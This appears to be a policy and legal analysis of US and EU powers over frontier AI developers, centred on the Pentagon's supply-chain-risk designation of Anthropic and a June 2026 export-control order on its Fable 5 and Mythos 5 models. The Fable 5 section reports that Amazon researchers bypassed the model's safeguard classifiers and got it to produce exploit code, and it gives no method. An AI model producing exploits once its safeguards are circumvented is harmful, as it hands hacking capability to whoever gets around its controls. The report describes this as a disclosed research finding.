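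To use section 4713, Hegseth had to find that the risk was significant, that removing Anthropic's products was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He could act before hearing Anthropic's objections by also finding the matter urgent. That made the designation quick, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the products.

Anthropic contested the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California and won. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the appeals court in Washington. The section 4713 designation remains in force, although Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

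The ban covers products used "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review are unsure whether that includes products such as a contractor's accounting software, and they expect some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. They also think the ruling would let officials designate a software company because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. This could also hurt the government, because suppliers may charge more or decline to sell to it if ordinary features of their products can get them banned.

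### Compulsion and takeover

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' when he considers this necessary for national defence. Presidents have read that condition broadly. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that both parties have turned the act into a general tool of economic intervention. Under Commerce Department rules, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days, depending on the order's rating, to accept or reject a priority order, and may reject it only on limited grounds. The government must pay, and the company can go to court, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains.

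Officials can specify exactly what they want under the act, but it may not entitle them to everything they ask for. An order for priority access to an existing model would resemble the act's earlier uses for medical supplies and baby formula, but an order to train a version without its safety limits would not. In the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said that no administration had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe. Trying to do so would risk a court defeat that would weaken the threat of using the act in later disputes.

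*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) sets the main limit on outright seizure. That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act then included a procedure for seizing property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". Eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power he used.

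Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard guide to such cases. Under it, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had refused in 1947 to let presidents seize businesses to settle labour disputes. Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure provisions lapse in 1953, so a president who took over an AI developer by order would have no obvious statute to rely on.

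Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, but the Constitution would still require fair compensation, and Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by September. A takeover is also the least precise power, since it affects every product and customer the company has. The steel companies got their mills back in working order, but an AI developer that won its case after eight weeks might find that its best researchers had left and its rivals had moved ahead.

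### Investigations and the EU's powers

Regulators can demand documents and testimony, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to do in its 2026 inquiry into AI companies. The FTC enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can contest the FTC's demands, and the agency needs a court to enforce them, so an investigation usually takes months or years and does little to stop an imminent release. Investigations cost the government little, and the FTC can tailor the remedy closely to the practice it objects to.

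The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer sees the preliminary findings and can respond before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

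These steps make the EU's powers slower to use than a letter from the US government, but more precise, because the Commission can act against one model for a stated reason. Using these powers aggressively could deprive European users of a leading model or persuade its developer not to release the next one in Europe.

### Soft nationalization

A government can gain much of the control that comes with ownership without owning a company. In soft nationalization, officials combine testing, reporting duties, contracts, export controls and security clearances until a company cannot easily make major decisions without the government. The Cairo Review predicts that this would happen in stages. Officials would first find out what developers are building, then gain a say over training runs and releases, and later move some of the work into classified programmes and direct how developers use their computing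 capacity. The process could speed up if a military came to depend on a model, or if officials discovered a large training run too late.

The main argument for expecting soft nationalization is that it is easier than full nationalization. Officials already have most of the powers they would need, no single step looks like a seizure, and investors keep supplying the money. Some AI executives reportedly believe that officials already expect early access to new models, regardless of the voluntary order's terms. In June, Trump raised the idea of the government taking stakes in leading developers, and his administration already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

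However, the government's powers belong to agencies that want different things. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was excluding the company. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its November chip rule, and WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. Heavier control also gives customers a reason to choose open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, that Washington cannot switch off. The idea that such control amounts to nationalization is hard to test, because governments also supervise banks and airlines closely without anyone calling them nationalized.

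The evidence so far fits the early stages best. Officials see more models before release than they used to. Their clearest attempt to control a release was the June letter, which Commerce partly reversed after about two and a half weeks. There is much less evidence that officials direct developers' work.

### What developers can withhold

A developer can refuse to supply a new model, stop helping with an old one or cut off a customer's access. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, explores this through an invented dispute. The government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the best available within about three months. It then obtains the newest one, but the model refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it, and officials need the company's staff to change that.

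These staff are the developer's other main strength. According to jhallard, a few researchers can make the difference between a leading model and an average one, and much of what they know is not written down. They can leave at will, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many are rich enough not to need the job. In the scenario, the staff produce the retrained model under compulsion, but take twice as long as usual, and several senior people resign.

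The essay also predicts that a public fight with the government would scare investors and make it hard for the developer to raise money. That has not happened to Anthropic, whose valuation rose after the Pentagon excluded it. But this is only a partial test of the prediction, because nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model.

Withholding has become riskier for developers since the September ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* summarises section 4713 as being concerned with whether a supplier could deny or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A developer that reminds officials it can refuse may therefore help them justify a designation.

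A developer can delay government action by suing. Anthropic sued over the section 3252 designation on 9 March, according to *ICYMI*, a note on the legal site WileyConnect, and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. A lawsuit also makes officials explain their decisions. But a government that can act under either of two statutes needs to win under only one of them, as the two rulings on Anthropic showed.

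Public appeals can make a government's action harder to sustain. After the June letter, a group of cybersecurity experts urged officials to reverse it, and members of Congress from both parties questioned how BIS was using its powers. Allied governments may also object if their companies lose access to a model.

Finally, a developer's collapse could cause widespread damage. Cloud companies have invested in the leading developers and built data centres in reliance on those developers' long-term purchase commitments, so a government might have to rescue a company that it had pressured too hard. The rescue would probably reduce the company's independence, though, by adding government board seats and reporting duties.

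### Apple, the FBI and the alternative supplier

All these developer powers weaken if the government can get what it needs from someone else. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. It refused, arguing in an open letter that such software would endanger all its customers.

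The day before the March court hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way into the iPhone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped the case, so the courts never decided whether it could have forced Apple to write the software. A 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit that located this supplier had begun asking outside companies for help only shortly before the government went to court. The report also found that the supplier had already done about 90% of the work. If the FBI had known this earlier, it might have had no reason to fight Apple.

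A government that needs an alternative to one AI developer can usually turn to another. The Associated Press reported in February that Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. But if one of Anthropic's own agents causes an incident, officials may have no other developer who can help.

### Does the developer's bargain wear out?

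The economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), in which foreign companies lose bargaining power after they invest. Before a mining company builds a mine, the host government needs its money and skill, so it offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the mine is running, the government can demand more, because the company cannot take the mine away, the risk of failure has gone, and local people have learned how to operate it.

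Data centres fit this pattern quite well because they are expensive, hard to move, and dependent on local power and permits. Models and staff fit it badly, since researchers can leave and a government that has obtained one set of weights will soon want the next. Unlike a mine, the developer's investment is never finished, so the developer has something new to bargain with every few months.

Stephen Kobrin reached a similar conclusion about manufacturing in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987). He did not find the steady loss of company bargaining power that Vernon had seen in mining and oil, and an important reason was that manufacturing technology kept changing. Changing technology protects AI developers only while their models keep improving. If new models stopped improving much, or open-weight models caught up, a government could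 keep using what it had, and the developer's position would start to look like the mining company's.

### Speed and precision

The table ranks the main powers from fastest to slowest. The timings are rough, especially for powers that nobody has yet used against a frontier developer.

| Power | Held by | Time to take effect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access or technical help | Developer | Hours | High: one customer or service |
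| Export-control letter | Government | Hours | Low in June 2026: all users of two models |
| Contract cancellation | Government | Days | High: one contract |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Government | Days, then up to 180 days for removal | Low: one company's products across an agency and its contractors |
| Lawsuit seeking an injunction | Developer | Weeks | High: one government decision |
| Defense Production Act order | Government | Weeks | High on paper: one product or service |
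| EU order on a model | Government | Months | High: one model in one market |
| FTC investigation | Government | Months or years | High: one business practice |
| Takeover | Government | Months or years, if Congress must act first | Very low: the whole company |

Apart from takeover, the government's fastest ways of controlling a company's wider business are also its least precise. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration in June. It was fast because officials skipped the consultation that might have revealed that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Narrowing the order then took weeks of negotiation. The appeals court accepted a similar tradeoff of precision for speed when it let the Pentagon make a "clean break" with Anthropic, without a slow review of each system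 that used Claude. Officials in a hurry also tend to worry more about restricting too little than too much, because people are more likely to blame them for an attack than for lost sales.

A government can cancel a contract and a developer can cut off a customer quickly and precisely, because each side controls its own contracts or accounts and knows which ones it has. Officials have to use blunter measures when they want to stop many people from using a model and only the developer knows who those people are.

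## When a developer refuses: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a frontier developer refusing a government demand, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its records. Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

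### From the contract to the deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Lin, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change the model or shut it off once the military had it.

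In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December until 4 March.

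Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

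Both sides were also taking public positions. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and repeated the argument to the New York Times in February.

When Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

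### The break and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final.

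Officials did the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. In the memo, Michael objected to terms that went further than the law and to what he called "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also accused Anthropic of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and of questioning how the military had used Claude during an operation. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to that use.

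On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater".

OpenAI described its terms more fully on 8 July. It said its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list covers both of Anthropic's exclusions and adds a third.

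So a rival apparently got in writing much of what Anthropic had lost its contract for requesting. The explanation may be who interprets the limits. The effect of a ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on who decides which weapons are autonomous. If the Pentagon decides, it can sign the ban and still regard itself as free to do anything lawful. OpenAI's statement says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". According to Michael, Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

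Other developers were supplying the Pentagon's new internal network by February. Hegseth's January order applied to any contract for AI services, so rivals that signed later would have had to accept the "any lawful use" clause in some form unless he made an exception.

### Each side's best case

The Pentagon argues that commanders need to know in advance that a system will carry out any lawful request. A military can plan around a weak product more easily than around one whose maker may object in the middle of a war. Elected officials, unlike software companies, also answer to voters for military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control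 over lawful military uses.

Michael has described the restrictions as broader than the two exclusions in dispute. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defence contractors (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). According to Lin, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two in dispute. Michael may have been describing terms that still apply because the two sides never signed the new ones.

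Anthropic's argument starts from a seller's ordinary right to choose what it sells. The company was open about its limits, the Pentagon had worked under them for two years, and Anthropic offered to leave quietly. On this view, a government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else, but it may not use its powers to ruin the seller for explaining its reasons in public.

A weakness in Anthropic's position is that it mixed technical reasons with reasons based on its values. Poor reliability is a temporary problem that better models and joint tests could resolve. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that no test result would settle. An official who accepted the technical objection could still worry about what else the company's values might later rule out.

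### The ruling in California

Lin heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

In a retaliation case, the company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found the motive in the officials' words, such as Hegseth's reference to "a master class in arrogance". She also found no supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the record from before the dispute became public.

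The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because of the government's own filings, which argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Accepting the clause on 27 February would not have ruled this out, yet Michael was still trying to sign a contract a week later. Lin concluded that officials would probably have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

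Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael's memo relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained that this was technically impossible. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison an update, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it.

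The designation failed under the statute too. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. It had already told the court in March that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

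She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

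On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Since Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model, Katsas thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

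The majority saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

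Henderson warned in her dissent that under the ruling, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had passed the law to address dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

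Lin's record casts some doubt on the majority's evidence. The government's briefs repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Those refusals are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system. The majority's legal argument depends less on such incidents, because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and could train more into the next one.

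### How both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive by the supplier | Required | Not required |
| Government's main motive | Punishing public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice before the decision | Required here | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
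| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

The two courts ruled on different orders under different statutes, so the Pentagon can obey both rulings. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Her ruling prevents the government from enforcing Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's commercial boycott. The Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

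The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both designations at about the same time and over the same dispute. Plausibly, the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems because of the contract refusal, and the government went so much further because it was angry about the publicity. If so, each court was roughly right about the part of the affair that mattered most to its decision. It is still unclear whether the Pentagon would have used a security statute at all if Anthropic had refused in private.

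Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority extended a law about hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor, and that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on due process (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Lin had relied on one of those precedents, an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit required the government to give notice before labelling the firm Hesai a Chinese military company. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse the rehearing, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

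An interagency review under section 4713 could extend the ban to civilian agencies, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

### Was there a deal to make?

The Pentagon and Anthropic could have compromised on the uses themselves. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts after the designation. For example, they could have allowed particular weapons after joint testing, or defined mass surveillance by the number of people affected.

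Control over the decision was harder to divide. Anthropic offered to consider exceptions, but someone had to grant them, and Michael took the offer as a demand for a veto. A panel that neither side controlled might have helped, or a written test that officials could apply without calling the company. Each side would still have needed to trust the other's later conduct. Anthropic feared that "lawful" would come to cover more than it could accept, and the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would build its own limits into a later model. Powell says commitment problems like these often lie behind issues that seem indivisible.

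Public statements made both problems worse. Hegseth's January order applied to everyone, so an exception for Anthropic would have undercut it. Once Amodei had said on 26 February that his conscience forbade accepting the clause, he could not accept it without contradicting himself. But Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a deal was still possible. The press published Amodei's angry memo to staff that same day, and Michael later cited it in court. The leak may have hurt the talks, although the court record does not establish why they ended.

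### How far willing rivals weakened the refusal

Anthropic's rivals gave the Pentagon a better outside option, but this does not fully explain why it walked away. Suppose, using invented numbers, unrestricted Claude is worth 1 to the Pentagon and a rival's model is worth 0.8, but switching would reduce that by 0.1. The Pentagon should then accept any deal with Anthropic worth more than 0.7. Claude with two uses excluded would probably be worth more than that, perhaps 0.95, unless officials planned to rely heavily on those two uses.

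The calculation changes if an exception for one supplier encourages the others to ask for their own. If officials value the resulting loss at 0.3, the deal with Anthropic is worth only 0.65, and they prefer the rival. Hegseth's insistence on one clause for all suppliers fits this explanation. So does Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would be useful only if other companies were watching. If officials aimed to deter other suppliers from seeking exceptions, they only partly succeeded, because OpenAI still announced written limits in July.

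Good substitutes also weaken the government's case for punishment. If other developers could do the work, and Anthropic was offering to help with the transition, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere. The Pentagon argued in court that this would not deal with Claude inside subcontractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors and that Michael had never raised the point in his memo.

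The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's models was slow and incomplete. According to Freedom Bunker's account of CNBC's reporting, the military used them in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Mythos was even harder to replace. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it in April, and in May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and fix software flaws. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic as a supplier of a general assistant, but Anthropic kept some bargaining power where it offered something that rivals lacked.

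A refusal also does little to prevent a use if a competitor will allow it. Anthropic kept its model out of the two disputed uses, but the Pentagon could still seek the same services from other suppliers. Whether it gets them now depends largely on how OpenAI and the others interpret and enforce their terms.

### What the fight cost

Anthropic lost the chance to earn up to $200 million under the contract. Its executives estimated that if all the government's measures stood, revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50–100%, and total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

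The worst measures did not last long enough to test the forecast of those billions. Lin blocked Trump's order and the commercial boycott on 26 March, 27 days after they were announced. The narrower section 4713 exclusion stayed in force, but Anthropic evidently could withstand it. Its flotation in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, about 400 times the most it could have earned from the contract. The shares sold at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17. They had fallen to about $88 by the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

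The Pentagon's losses are harder to put in dollars. It had to remove a product it had used for two years, check its systems for signs of tampering and defend two lawsuits. Its suppliers were harmed as well. Trade associations told Lin that members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to re-engineer what they sold to the government because it contained work done with Claude.

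## When a government acts within hours: the Fable 5 order

The Pentagon and Anthropic had exchanged draft clauses for nearly three months before their talks broke down. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline about a day after an outside company warned the White House about them. No court has established the facts. The evidence consists of three government letters that reporters obtained, Anthropic's own statements, a few remarks by named officials, and many anonymous accounts, some of which contradict each other.

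### The release, and the distrust behind it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that could help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be short of anything dangerous.

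Officials knew the release was coming. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. It also cites an Anthropic source who went further and said the company had received explicit approval. Nobody has produced a document that settles which account is right. Review before release was voluntary, so officials had no formal approval to give.

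Relations were already strained over an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 recipients, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without needing a threat. If the Post is right, Commerce probably did not devise its order in a single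 afternoon.

### Thursday and Friday

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he mentioned it during a call about something else, and officials suggested that he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reported that at least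 five other companies, which it did not name, had also contacted officials by Friday morning.

Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Dario Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for him around noon. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government told the company at 1 p.m. to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details.

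Amodei joined three calls that day with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour and left the other safeguards working. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to one unnamed White House official.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about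 10 p.m. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

### The competing accounts

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask before they ordered? | They spent hours "begging" the company to work with them | They set a 90-minute deadline and never asked | Unnamed people on both sides (Politico) |
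| Could they reach Amodei? | He was at a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false"; he was on the phone within 75 minutes | Unnamed officials; an Anthropic spokesperson and an unnamed person close to the company |
| Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | Yes | No | David Sacks, by name; unnamed sources close to Anthropic |
| What did the bypass unlock? | Hacking abilities close to those of Mythos | Routine defensive work that weaker models can do | Mostly unnamed officials; Anthropic, in published statements |
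| Had a China-linked group gained access? | Officials suspected so | Officials never raised it | One unnamed source; an Anthropic spokesperson |

The dispute over the calls is partly about wording. A deadline set at 1 p.m. expired at 2:30, but the order came almost three hours later, and the two sides talked in between. Officials could therefore have set a 90-minute deadline and also spent much of the afternoon urging Anthropic to give way. An official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a first request around noon.

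The charge of "recklessness" comes from one unnamed senior official cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a long-standing critic of Anthropic, gave the fullest account of any named person. He wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico did not list Sacks among those on the calls. The claim about a China-linked group comes from a single source in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The article does not identify the group or explain how officials learned of it.

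The technical disagreement matters most. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. It also says that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of line with the research, though she had received the report from Anthropic. Anthropic's first statement described the flaw a little more favourably than its later one, because it mentioned minor vulnerabilities but left out the exploit code.

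Officials were worried about what else lay behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level of Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that a weaker model could have produced the same answers, because someone who bypasses the safeguards of a Mythos-class model may later get much more out of it. Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only the outer margin of behaviour that its classifiers blocked as a precaution. It also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak one day. That is a good reason for officials to be nervous, though it applies to every developer's models.

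The government has not published its evidence. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agrees that both are extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, CAISI does not seem to have thought the original safeguards weak.

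### The eighteen days

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks with CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department ended the next day without relief, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By 18 June the two sides were working on a more achievable goal, a joint way of judging when a jailbreak is serious.

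In his second letter, on Friday 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The less protected model came back first because Anthropic could name everyone who would use it.

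On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to

- detect and address security risks proactively,
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and
- report malicious activity to the government.

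Commerce may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. The second condition makes the deal lopsided, because Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its market again. In the parts of the letter that reporters have described, Lutnick did not promise to give notice of a future order or to explain it.

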